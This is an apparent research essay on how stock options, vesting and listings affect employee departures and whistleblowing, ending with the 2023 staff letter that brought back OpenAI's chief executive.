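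Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used records of individual employees to see how closely people time their exits to vesting dates. Chen (2025), in *Employee Stock Options*, a literature review for a Swedish government agency, lists their sample as US-listed Chinese companies between 1999 and 2014. They used a bunching model, which compares the number of departures around vesting dates with the number expected if those dates did not matter. Shortly after vesting, option holders quit at a rate 88 to 239 percent above normal. If one in 100 would usually quit in a given month, about two or three would quit just after vesting. The increase appeared only among people who left by choice, and it was larger when their unexercised options were worth more.

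Gong and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a delay of three to five months. A delay that long could easily keep a critic at the company until after it launches a product she thinks is unsafe, though not for her whole career.

### When vesting suddenly ends

If unvested equity keeps people from leaving, some should leave as soon as the vesting condition disappears. FAS 123-R, a US accounting rule adopted in December 2004, gave companies a reason to remove that condition. It required them to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options from earlier years. Companies could avoid part of that expense by letting the old options vest immediately, and 723 did so for their executives.

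In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) studied what those executives did next. On average, a chief executive's options vested 19 months early, so a CEO who left could keep another $0.8 million of options, about a year's equity pay.

Companies chose whether to speed up vesting, and those that expected their chief executive to leave might have chosen differently. The researchers therefore relied on the rule's deadlines. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May could wait until 2006. Companies had chosen their financial year-ends long before, for unrelated reasons. Departures rose first at the companies with the earlier deadline, and a year later at the others.

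The rate at which chief executives left voluntarily rose from 5 percent to 21.2 percent when the share of options that vested early was one standard deviation higher. Turnover among a wider group of top executives rose from 8.8 percent to 21.3 percent. The increase was greatest among chief executives who would otherwise have waited longest for their options to vest or whose unvested options had gained the most value.

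The companies' shares fell by 1.5 percent more than expected around the announcements of these departures, an average loss of $29 million in market value. The companies then paid their remaining executives 11 percent more than similar companies that had lost nobody paid theirs.

Executives hold far more equity than most staff, other companies compete hard for them, and some can afford to retire. Jochem and colleagues provide strong evidence that vesting delays departures, but their figures for executives don't show how many engineers would leave if their shares vested tomorrow.

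These studies of vesting also looked at listed companies, where employees can usually sell their shares soon after earning them. Private startups add exercise deadlines and listing conditions, so equity could do more to keep people from leaving them than these estimates suggest.

### What happens after a listing?

A stock market listing lets employees sell their vested shares but not their unvested ones. An employee who has stayed only for the listing can then sell and leave, while one with large unvested grants still has a reason to stay.

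Companies tend to list when they are doing well or have just made a breakthrough, so simply comparing the years before and after a listing could mislead. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) instead compared companies that completed a listing with companies that applied to list in the same year and then withdrew. The research covered nearly 2,000 companies from 1985 to 2003 (Andrews, 2013).

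Companies that withdraw their applications to list may also have been weaker to begin with. To address this, Shai Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each application. The index rose by an average of 3 percent for companies that went on to list and fell by an average of 6 percent for those that withdrew. A two-month dip can stop a listing but should have little direct effect on a company's research over the next five years. He could therefore compare the two groups partly as if chance had decided which companies listed.

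In a 2011 working paper, Bernstein tracked inventors through their patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer. He classified about 13,300 inventors as stayers, leavers or newcomers. Listing made inventors 18 percent more likely to leave within five years. At companies that listed, the leavers had produced more widely cited patents before the listing than the stayers had, while the reverse was true at companies that withdrew their plans to list. Listed companies also hired many more new inventors, whose patents were less widely cited than those of the inventors who had left.

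This method misses anyone who retired, stopped inventing or joined a company without filing a patent there. It also covers only inventors, a small and unusual part of the workforce.

*Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) applied the same Nasdaq method to US Census records, which cover all of a company's employees in the states that supplied data. It studied about 800 biotech and computer companies that applied to list. On average, 4.7 percent of staff left for startups within three years, and the paper estimates that a completed listing raised this to 17.5 percent. Moves to established companies did not increase. People who left for startups had earned 10 to 12 percent more than those who left for established companies, so their employers had probably valued them.

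These results depend heavily on the Nasdaq method. Without it, Babina and colleagues found no difference in moves to startups between companies that completed their listings and companies that withdrew them, and Bernstein found no difference in patent quality. Both explain that better companies are more likely to complete a listing, which hides the listing's effect in a plain comparison. That is plausible, but the Nasdaq method's estimates mainly describe companies whose listing depended on the state of the market. Staff may behave differently at a company with eager investors, which would have listed anyway, and this is a reason for caution in using the estimates to predict departures after Anthropic's listing.

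A tender offer might have a similar effect to a listing if people leave because the cash frees them to, but it should change much less if they leave because a listed company is a different place to work. Babina and colleagues tested the first explanation by checking whether more people left when share prices in the industry had risen strongly over the previous two years, since employees' stakes would then have gained more. They found this pattern only among men. They found no sign that a change of culture drove people out, although they measured culture only by whether the chief executive had left.

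In a later paper, *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (2020), the same economists studied a broader range of industries and counted only people who took key positions at startups. About 2.3 percent of staff did so within three years, and a completed listing raised that share by more than five percentage points. This time the economists favoured a different explanation, that managers of listed companies face pressure for short-term profit and take fewer risks, so people with entrepreneurial ambitions leave. The effect was strongest among younger and better-paid staff and in high-technology companies. Better-paid staff are also likely to hold more shares, so money could still be part of the explanation.

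Bernstein found some support for the management explanation. Inventors were less likely to leave after a listing when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore better protected from investors. Inventors at those companies could have sold their shares just as easily, so cash alone cannot explain the difference. He could not rule out that wealth also weakened inventors' reasons to stay.

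None of these researchers studied tender offers, which give employees cash without bringing in public shareholders or quarterly reports. Their work makes it likely that some staff will leave after a listing, but it is weak evidence that selling shares alone would cause them to leave.

### Rivals that replace unvested equity

A rival employer can compensate a recruit for the unvested shares she gives up, with cash on joining or with its own shares. This is often called a buyout or make-whole award. Such awards can be expensive in a boom. By Oyer and Schaefer's figures, a rival would have needed about $71,000, close to ten months' salary, to replace a middle manager's options at the median company after good industry news.

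An offer that matches the value of the lost shares may still leave the recruit worse off. Suppose an engineer has $600,000 of unvested shares that would vest evenly over the next two years. A rival offers $600,000 of its own shares on the usual four-year schedule, with a one-year cliff. If neither share price changes, she will have earned $150,000 after one year instead of $300,000, and $300,000 after two years instead of $600,000. To match what she would have earned by staying for those two years, the rival would have to offer $1.2 million in shares or add cash.

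Moving also gives her new golden handcuffs. If she objects to something at the new company and it dismisses her in the eleventh month, she loses the whole $600,000 grant. At her old company, she would have earned $275,000 by then and could have lost only the rest. A buyout reduces the money an employee loses by leaving one employer, but it may increase the amount she risks by dissenting at the next.

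An employee's decision to leave also depends on the kind of shares a rival offers. A listed rival can grant shares that she can sell as they vest, which may be worth more to her than a private company's shares with the same stated value. If she moves to a private rival, she exchanges one holding that she may be unable to sell for another, and she has to judge whether the rival's valuation is realistic.

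Whether an employee gets a buyout can depend on when she looks for a new job. A rival has a reason to replace equity that an engineer would give up by joining it. If her employer has already dismissed her, that equity is gone and she has less to bargain with. The prospect of a buyout therefore helps people who leave quietly more reliably than people who object first and look for work afterwards.

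Companies know that rivals can hire away their staff. Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley employers illegally agreed not to hire each other's workers, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2015, as Aldatmaz and colleagues recount. A lawful alternative is to match rivals' pay. *Neighborhood Matters*, a study of how location affects option plans, quotes an interview with an executive at a Seattle retailer: "We give options to rank and file employees because Microsoft does."

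Erik Lie and Tingting Que found systematic evidence that companies use options to retain staff (*On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). They studied US state courts' adoption of the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court stop someone from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead her to reveal trade secrets and so cause her old employer irreparable harm. Where courts adopted the doctrine, companies granted fewer options to both executives and ordinary staff. When Florida, Michigan and Texas later rejected it, companies there granted more.

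For ordinary staff, the cuts were larger at companies with nearby rivals or high research spending. Companies evidently see option grants and legal limits on changing jobs as partial substitutes. When competition for staff increases, employees may therefore receive both better outside offers and larger unvested grants, so leaving does not necessarily cost them less.

### What departures leave out

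Employment records can show when someone left and where she went, but they rarely show why, or whether she had argued with her manager first. In the example of a company with 1,000 employees, the option grant keeps about 20 people a year who would otherwise have left. Turnover falls by the same amount whether those people press for changes, as Hirschman thought people could when leaving is hard, carry out decisions they dislike, or put less effort into their work.

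Many of the 20 may have no complaint about the company's conduct and just want higher pay or a different city, so we can't use a fall in departures to count silenced critics. A rise in departures after a listing doesn't show that people are leaving in protest either. Many of those who left in the Census studies went to startups and may have wanted to build something of their own.

Of these studies, Bernstein's comes closest to measuring effort. It found that citations to new patents by inventors who stayed after a listing fell by 48 percent relative to similar patents. Some of these inventors may have been doing as little as possible while they waited for their remaining shares to vest. But their managers may equally have moved them to safer projects, and the companies as a whole filed about as many patents as before.

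If employees time their objections the way they time their resignations, complaints should become more common just after vesting dates. A researcher could check this by matching a company's vesting dates with its internal complaint records, but none of these studies used such records.

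## Does equity discourage reporting of wrongdoing?

Researchers have looked for the effect of equity on dissent mainly in whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it. Accusations made to a regulator or a newspaper often leave a record that outsiders can study, unlike most arguments with a manager. Studies have found that companies accused of falsifying their accounts gave ordinary staff more stock options during the alleged falsification, and that whistleblowers were rarer where the grants were larger. Whether the options caused the silence is much less certain, and there is better evidence that people keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs.

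### Option grants during misreporting

When a company overstates its profits, its share price stays too high, which makes its employees' options worth more. Employees would lose that gain if the misreporting were exposed. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) argued in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that managers who misreport therefore have a reason to grant more options, and they looked for signs of this in companies' grants.

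The researchers searched a Stanford database of class actions, lawsuits that shareholders bring as a group, and found 784 cases of alleged financial misreporting at 663 companies, in lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. Together, the cases covered 1,243 years of alleged violations, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had faced no such allegation.

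The table shows the average option grants to ordinary staff that Posner (2016) reported in a commentary for the law firm Cooley. Each figure is the shares covered by the new options, as a percentage of all the company's shares.

| Companies and period | Options granted |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting began | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of the misreporting until its discovery | 2.49% |
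| Accused companies, after the misreporting became public | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |

During the misreporting, the accused companies granted 54 percent more options than the control companies, but only about 15 percent more than they themselves had granted before. Nearly two-thirds of the gap with the control group therefore existed before the misreporting began. Grants fell by a third after the misreporting became public, when employees' silence could no longer conceal it.

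Call and colleagues next compared accused companies that had a whistleblower with those that did not. They counted employees who had gone to regulators or the media, so they were measuring external voice. Companies with a whistleblower had granted options on an average of 1.37 percent of their shares during the misreporting, and companies without one had granted 2.44 percent, or 78 percent more. (The table's 2.49 percent is higher than both averages, so it must come from a somewhat different set of companies or years.) There was a similar gap in the options that staff already held, which covered 3.47 percent of the shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14 percent at the others.

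Morris (2017) points out in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud* that only about 10 percent of the companies had a whistleblower. The comparison therefore depends on a fairly small group, and in most cases the misreporting came to light without an insider's accusation.

### Did the options cause the silence?

In a critique published alongside the study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Sloan (2016) called the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, puzzling in several respects and open to other explanations. Call and colleagues also call their evidence "circumstantial", because they could not observe why any employee spoke up or stayed silent.

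Two of Richard Sloan's alternative explanations address the link between misreporting and large option grants. A company short of cash may both exaggerate its profits and pay staff in options. Or a company that has inflated its share price may pay staff in options because overpriced shares are a cheap way to pay them. In both cases, managers would grant more options during a fraud without intending to silence anyone.

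Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both explanations on 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. They studied earnings management, which includes lawful ways of making profits look better than they are. For example, a company can offer customers unusually easy credit to bring sales forward, or make more goods than it needs, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the apparent cost of each one. Companies did more of this when ordinary staff held more options, and neither a shortage of cash nor overpriced shares accounted for the link.

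These results weaken Sloan's two explanations, but they come from ordinary companies rather than companies accused of fraud. Holderness and colleagues also did not measure whistleblowing, and they could not tell whether executives or ordinary staff had managed the earnings. Large option grants could lead to misreporting as well as follow from it, because staff with many options gain from a higher share price and may help to inflate it. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) reports that links between accounting staff's incentives and the quality of financial reports are stronger where senior executives have more to gain from misreporting.

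Reverse causation could also affect the whistleblowing result. An accusation can end a fraud early. If companies grant more options the longer a fraud continues, companies with a whistleblower would have smaller average grants simply because their frauds ended sooner.

Other factors could lead companies both to grant more options and to be accused of misreporting. Oyer and Schaefer found that companies with volatile share prices were more likely to grant options widely. Shareholders tend to sue after a sharp fall in the price, so volatile companies may also attract more lawsuits, whether or not they have misreported. Volatility could explain why the accused companies granted more options than the control group even before the misreporting, but not why their grants rose during it.

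Company size may distort the comparison between companies with and without a whistleblower. A company with 50,000 employees has more people who might discover a fraud than one with 500, and journalists are more interested in it. Large, mature companies also tend to grant options on a smaller percentage of their shares, so they could have more whistleblowers and smaller grants even if options had no effect on whether employees speak up. Researchers can adjust for size, but adjusting for a company's culture is harder. According to AthensCEO, the research behind the study linked a culture of arrogance to both misreporting and pay in shares. Such a culture might also keep staff silent regardless of their equity.

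Undetected fraud probably biases the results in the other direction, making the link between options and silence look weaker than it is. If options kept employees so quiet that nobody discovered the misreporting, those companies are missing from the sample of known misreporters, and some may be in the control group.

The sample also doesn't capture complaints made inside the company. If options lead employees to complain to managers instead of a newspaper, companies with large grants would have fewer public accusations even if their employees objected just as often. In the cases Call and colleagues studied, however, any such complaints evidently failed to stop the misreporting in time.

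It is also unclear whether the options were valuable enough to silence anyone. A 2010 study by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found that when whistleblowers made public allegations, the accused company's shares fell by an average of 2.8 percent relative to the market over five days. In a hypothetical company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, if employees' options covered 6.14 percent of the shares, the average for companies without a whistleblower, each employee would on average hold options on $12,280 of shares. A 2.8 percent fall would cost them at most $344. At 3.47 percent, the average for companies with a whistleblower, the same fall would cost at most $194, and the $150 difference is a very weak reason to keep quiet about fraud.

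A few employees might have much more at stake, such as the finance staff, who are best placed to notice false accounts and may hold more options than average. The share price can also fall much further when a fraud is fully exposed than when it is first alleged. If the shares lost half their value, the average employee would lose at most $6,140 at one company and $3,470 at the other, which is still modest compared with losing a job. When Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the study's three authors, discussed a scandal at the bank Wells Fargo that involved some 5,300 employees, he blamed their silence on fear of dismissal and did not mention their shares.

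The evidence that managers granted more options during misreporting is thus stronger than the evidence that the options kept employees quiet. Managers may try to buy silence with grants that are too small to have much effect. Even when a grant does keep employees quiet, the reason may not be fear of a loss, since employees who hold many options may prefer to believe that the accounts are honest.

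### Experiments on stock pay

In an experiment, researchers decide who receives which kind of pay, so a company's culture or finances cannot distort the result. However, participants only say what they would do.

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions to Blow the Whistle* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock, which managers cannot yet sell, with unrestricted stock, which they can sell at any time. With large rewards for whistleblowing, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing than unrestricted stock did. Without large rewards, restricted stock could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

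A manager with unrestricted shares who discovers a fraud can sell before anyone else finds out. Rose and colleagues suggest that this may tempt her to sell and say nothing. If she sells, she has another reason to stay silent, because selling on such knowledge is normally insider trading and reporting the fraud could draw investigators' attention to her sale.

A manager with restricted shares can't avoid the loss this way, so she has to compare the loss from exposure now with the loss from exposure later. Suppose she holds $200,000 of restricted shares and expects a report to lower the price by 10 percent, which would cost her $20,000. If she says nothing, she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the fraud will come out before she can sell, which would lower the price by 40 percent. Her expected loss from silence is then $16,000, so staying quiet is $4,000 cheaper. If she thought the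 chance of later exposure was above one in four, reporting would be cheaper. A large reward could also outweigh the difference, which fits the experiment's results.

The value of stock options depends on their exercise price as well as on when they vest. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes a study of 211 people who had received options from an employer. Participants read about a manager whose yearly pay is about 80 percent options and who discovers that a more senior manager is inflating profits by recording expenses as assets. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

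The share price in the story was $30. Some participants read that the exercise price was $20, which made the options worth exercising, while others read that it was $40, which made them not worth exercising. The first quarter of the options could be exercised the next day or in four years, depending on the group. The table gives each group's average rating. The two approximate figures are calculated from the study's overall averages, assuming the groups were of equal size.

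| First options vest | Exercise price $20 | Exercise price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | 6.04 | about 5.4 |
| In four years | about 5.5 | 5.80 |

The participants with the most money within reach were the most willing to report. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people who are about to receive something valuable want to stop the damage to the company immediately. Another, less flattering, possible explanation is that these participants expected to sell their shares and so had little to fear from a fall in the price. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65 percent said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and most participants knew that this would be insider trading. However, those who planned to sell were no more likely than the others to say they would report, which counts against this explanation.

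The working paper also compares option holders with a separate group of 216 salaried employees. The option holders' average rating was 5.69 and the other group's was 5.85, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues treat this as support for Sloan's doubts about whether options reduce whistleblowing. But 57 percent of the comparison group said they had held stock options at some time, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never had any.

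These ratings are also suspiciously high. An average near 6 out of 7 suggests that most people would report a fraud, yet about nine in ten of the accused companies in the study by Call and colleagues had no known whistleblower. Some of their employees may have used a hotline that left no public trace, and many others presumably didn't know about the fraud. Still, participants risk nothing by telling a researcher that they would report, and an anonymous hotline removes much of the danger that a real employee would face. The experiments are better at showing which terms of a grant matter than at predicting how many people will speak up.

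### When losing a job costs less

Employees who dissent risk dismissal, which can be expensive even for those who own no shares. Governments can reduce that loss by paying more to people who lose their jobs. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits to test whether they lead employees to report more wrongdoing. Employers do not set these benefits, so the study avoids a major weakness of the research on options, in which companies that may have had something to hide chose the size of the grants.

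When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Recorded violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The increase came mainly from companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This is the pattern one would expect if higher benefits made employees less afraid of dismissal.

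*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another version of the study, rules out the possibility that complaints rose because more generous benefits led to more violations. It also estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9 percent if whistleblowers never lost their jobs. This estimate is less certain than the finding that complaints rise with benefits, because it extrapolates from benefits that only partly offset the loss of a job to complete protection.

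North Carolina provides a test in the other direction. In 2013 it cut the maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, so the most a person could receive fell from about $14,000 to $7,000. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied what happened to sexual harassment charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles them.

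Nobody can count unreported harassment, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the share of charges that had merit, which included those the employer settled and those for which the agency found reasonable cause. If people have more to lose from being fired, they should report only the more serious or clear-cut incidents. The share of charges with merit would then rise while more victims stayed silent. Suppose 100 people file charges and 25 of the charges have merit. If fear of being fired then stops 20 people with weaker but still genuine complaints from filing, 25 of the remaining 80 charges have merit, or 31 percent.

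After the cuts in North Carolina, the share rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30 percent relative to other states. It also tended to rise with unemployment, which makes a new job harder to find. This method is less direct than counting complaints because it assumes that harassment didn't become more severe for some other reason. But the two studies examined different kinds of wrongdoing and opposite changes in benefits, and both suggest that fear of losing a job is one cause of silence.

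Neither study was about equity, and the sums involved were small compared with many startup grants. A few thousand dollars of unemployment benefits would matter little to an engineer who would forfeit $600,000 of unvested shares. If such modest amounts affect whether people report wrongdoing, the shares could have a much larger effect. But the engineer may also have savings and several job offers, while someone on a low wage may need $7,000 to pay the rent. An extra $100,000 may therefore affect a well-paid engineer much less than scaling up the studies' results would suggest.

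### What happened to people who spoke up

Published cases show how often the fear of retaliation is justified. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (March 2026), Beri and Baker drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each case using interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Many results are ranges because some details were unavailable. The lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases fit the description, and the higher figure assumes that all of them do.

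Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, so harassment and other punishments were also common. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent, had little or no effect on 23 to 40 percent, and helped 17 to 30 percent. Some cases involved several kinds of retaliation, and at least four people received death threats.

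Fear of retaliation was a deterrent to reporting in 43 to 83 percent of the 30 cases. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was about as common, as was worry about losing social standing. Concern about the effect on the organisation was a known deterrent in only 2 cases. This suggests that whistleblowers worry far more about what will happen to them than about damage to their employer, and so perhaps more about dismissal than about the share price. But 43 percent of the cases involved government bodies, which have no shares, and the study did not record how much equity anyone held.

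All 30 people eventually spoke up, so the sample can't show how many others stayed silent out of fear. Beri and Baker warn that the sample is small and that famous cases may be unusual. Retaliation may also make a case more newsworthy, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. But people who expected severe retaliation may have kept quiet and never appeared on any list.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, but people who want to do the right thing may still be unable to afford it. Whistleblowers often went outside their organisation after reporting inside it had failed. Half first reported internally, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside.

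### From fraud at listed companies to disputes at startups

Employees at a successful startup can have far more at stake than the employees studied in research on options. The average employee at the imaginary $1 billion company had options on about $12,000 of shares, while many employees at the most valuable startups hold more than $1 million on paper. A 2.8 percent fall in the share price would cost someone with $1 million of shares $28,000, which is no longer trivial but is still small compared with losing a large unvested grant. The price effect is also slower at a private company because it has no daily share price. A damaging disclosure would reduce employees' wealth mainly through the price at the next funding round or tender offer.

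Private companies also face less outside scrutiny. Investors and analysts study a listed company's published accounts and may discover misreporting without help from staff. Few outsiders see a private company's accounts, and fewer know how it tests its products, so exposing wrongdoing depends more on employees. But they may be less willing to report it. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2021) cites research in which people at private companies were less likely to blow the whistle than people at listed ones. Equity could be the reason, but so could weaker legal protection or the lack of a hotline.

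Startups' small size is another reason to expect a stronger effect there. Holderness and colleagues found that the link between staff options and earnings management was stronger at companies with fewer employees, possibly because each person has more influence on the share price and colleagues watch one another more closely. The link was weaker where the board was more independent. Many startups have a small staff and a board on which the founders and their investors hold most of the seats.

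The findings on restricted stock apply quite directly to startups, whose employees must also weigh exposure now against exposure later, though they may have to wait years to sell. The reporting intentions of people who planned to sell immediately are a poor guide to what startup employees would do, unless a tender offer is about to open.

Evidence about fraud is harder to apply to conduct that is lawful but contested, such as releasing a product after what some staff consider too little testing. Misreporting is illegal, and a regulator can investigate it and punish the company. An employee who objects to a lawful decision often has no authority to report it to, only journalists and the public, and she may have no legal protection if she goes to them. She is less likely to succeed than someone who reports fraud, and may be more likely to be dismissed.

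But her objection may also be less threatening, because she can raise it at a meeting as an ordinary disagreement about risk. Motivated reasoning may play a larger part in her case than in a fraud, since the thoroughness of a test is a matter of judgement, while false accounts are plainly wrong.

There is some evidence that fear also suppresses lawful criticism. Dahl and Knepper cite a 2020 study by Sockin and Sojourner, which found that fear of retaliation discourages employees from posting negative reviews of their employers. Reviewers rarely allege crimes and can usually remain anonymous. An AI researcher who criticises her employer under her own name takes a greater risk. Beri and Baker note that whistleblowers at leading AI developers may give up lucrative careers and, because the industry is fairly close-knit, may also face serious social consequences for speaking up.

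## When do shares give employees more say?

Owning shares can make an employee reluctant to expose a problem, but it also gives her a reason to object when the company wastes money, ships faulty work or drives out people it depends on. Some shares also carry a vote. Survey evidence suggests that employees with a financial stake speak up more than others, though mainly to their coworkers and about their coworkers.

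### Owners and underperforming colleagues

*Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2010) examines what employees do when a colleague shirks. In theory, most should leave it to someone else to object, as with any objection whose benefits everyone shares. An employee should intervene only if p × G is greater than C, where p is the chance that intervening works, G is her part of the gain and C is the harm to her, such as the colleague's resentment.

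Suppose an engineer notices waste that costs her company $10 million, and thinks she has a 50 percent chance of stopping it by complaining. If she owns 0.01 percent of the company, her expected gain from complaining is $500. If she is an early hire who owns 1 percent, it is $50,000. Equity should therefore encourage this kind of objection most at small companies.

The three economists used the 2002 and 2006 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, and their own surveys of 14 companies that gave staff shares, options or part of the profits. Respondents rated how likely they would be to talk to a fellow employee who was not working as hard or as well as they should, to tell a manager, or to do nothing. About 2,200 people answered in the national survey and up to 38,000 at the companies. The economists combined the answers into a score from 3 (would stay out of it) to 12 (very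 likely to act).

They also gave each person points for the kinds of group pay they received and the amount of money involved. People with more points scored only slightly higher for intervening. Each extra point went with a rise of 0.07 to 0.12 in the national survey and 0.03 at the 14 companies. Employees at the companies who felt secure in their jobs scored 0.45 higher than those who didn't, about the same difference as 16 points of group pay. In the national survey, people who often took part in decisions at work scored 1.2 higher than those who did not.

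The results for shares alone are even weaker. At the companies, people who owned company stock scored 0.18 higher. When Freeman and colleagues accounted for more differences in jobs and pay, the gap shrank to 0.05, small enough to be due to chance. With the same adjustments, people who had received stock options in the past year still scored 0.21 higher. Neither the size of the grant nor the value of the shares people held made a clear difference.

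With profit sharing, the size of the payment did matter. Employees with a small profit share were less likely to intervene than those with none. By the study's estimates, the bonus had to reach about 30 percent of base pay before profit sharing made employees more likely to intervene. The economists argue that sharing profits makes people more afraid that colleagues will resent interference, and that only a large bonus outweighs this fear.

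The researchers surveyed staff at one company before and after it introduced a new profit-sharing plan. An asterisk marks a change too large to attribute to chance.

| | Before the plan | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for profit sharing | 59% | 88%* |
| Likely to talk to the colleague | 42% | 55%* |
| Likely to tell a manager | 64% | 68% |
| Likely to do nothing | 34% | 34% |

The proportion of staff who would act because poor work could reduce their bonus or stock value also rose, from 39 to 56 percent. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between people who chose different employers. But it comes from one company, with 273 people in the first survey and 428 in the second, and the researchers could not match individuals' answers across the two surveys. The plan also gave staff a share of profits rather than ownership of the company.

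People may not do what they predict in a survey, so at some companies the economists also asked what employees had done in the past. Of the employees who had seen a colleague underperform for an extended period, 34 percent had talked to the colleague, 46 percent had gone to a manager and 29 percent had done nothing. Among those who said they were very likely to talk to the colleague, 82 percent reported having done so. This gives some support to the predictions, although people who answer both questions in one sitting may want to seem consistent.

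As the theory predicts, the link between group pay and intervening was strongest in workplaces with fewer than ten people and faint in those with more than a hundred. Freeman and colleagues also emphasise trust. In the national survey, the link was strongest among people who strongly agreed that management was trustworthy, which makes sense if staff need to believe they will get their part of any gain. But in the company surveys, the link was about as strong among employees who graded management's trustworthiness D or F as among those who gave it an A.

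None of these questions measured criticism of management. An employee who confronts or reports a slow colleague is helping her managers do their job, and she risks annoying the colleague more than losing her job. The habit could even discourage dissent, because someone used to correcting colleagues who cost everyone money may treat one who talks to a newspaper similarly.

### Feeling like an owner

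Because the size of a person's holding seemed not to matter, Freeman and colleagues suggest that shares may work by changing employees' status, so that they begin to think like owners. Psychologists use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that an organisation is one's own. Employees can have this feeling without holding shares, and holding shares doesn't always produce it.

Linn Van Dyne and Jon Pierce tested the effects of feeling ownership in a 2004 study of three groups of employees. Those who felt more ownership did more for their organisation beyond their formal duties, according to their colleagues and supervisors, even when the researchers accounted for job satisfaction and commitment. This finding is only loosely connected with dissent, because supervisors tend to rate helpful people highly but may not do the same for people who accuse the company of wrongdoing.

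If feeling like an owner matters more than the amount of money, a company might encourage employees to speak up by giving them a small grant and a real part in decisions. Kruse, Freeman and Blasi found in *Do Workers Gain by Sharing Employee Outcomes Under Employee Ownership* that people more involved in group pay plans generally took a greater part in decisions, and also had better supervision and more training. That makes it harder to credit the shares themselves, because companies that share ownership may also be the ones that listen to their staff, and employees there might speak up just as much without stock.

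Unvested equity could weaken an employee's sense of ownership. She loses her unvested shares if she is dismissed, so her ownership depends on her managers' approval.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff staged the best-known collective objection at any AI company, in defence of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors controlled OpenAI through a non-profit and, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Staff's profit units gave them no vote on who sat on the board.

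By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had agreed to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. Employees then published a letter to the board, accusing it of undermining OpenAI's mission and warning that they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. Within about a day, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to remove Altman and now publicly regretted it.

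Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the staff. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The letter worked much as the models of exit and voice predict. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay, so they had somewhere to go. The company could hardly operate with only the roughly 70 people who had not signed. The number of signatures also protected each signer from dismissal.

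The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been preparing a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a reported valuation of $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. Even if Microsoft matched everyone's pay, it might not replace the value of the profit units they had already earned. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft. A former employee who knew the people involved told the publication that perhaps 70 percent of the signers were thinking about the share sale, though this figure was a guess.

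Yet a shared financial interest explains why people wanted the letter to succeed better than it explains why each of them signed. Suppose an employee had $2 million of vested units and expected them to lose half their value if Altman stayed away. She would have $1 million at stake, but one more name among 700 would barely change the odds, and she would get the benefit whether she signed or not. This is the same problem that should stop people from confronting a lazy colleague, and something other than the shared financial interest must have overcome it.

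Pressure from colleagues is one likely answer. According to Business Insider, long-serving employees, who had the most equity, drafted the letter and called others late at night to urge them to sign. Once most of the staff had signed, a missing name was easy to notice, and refusing may have been riskier than signing, especially as Altman looked increasingly likely to return.

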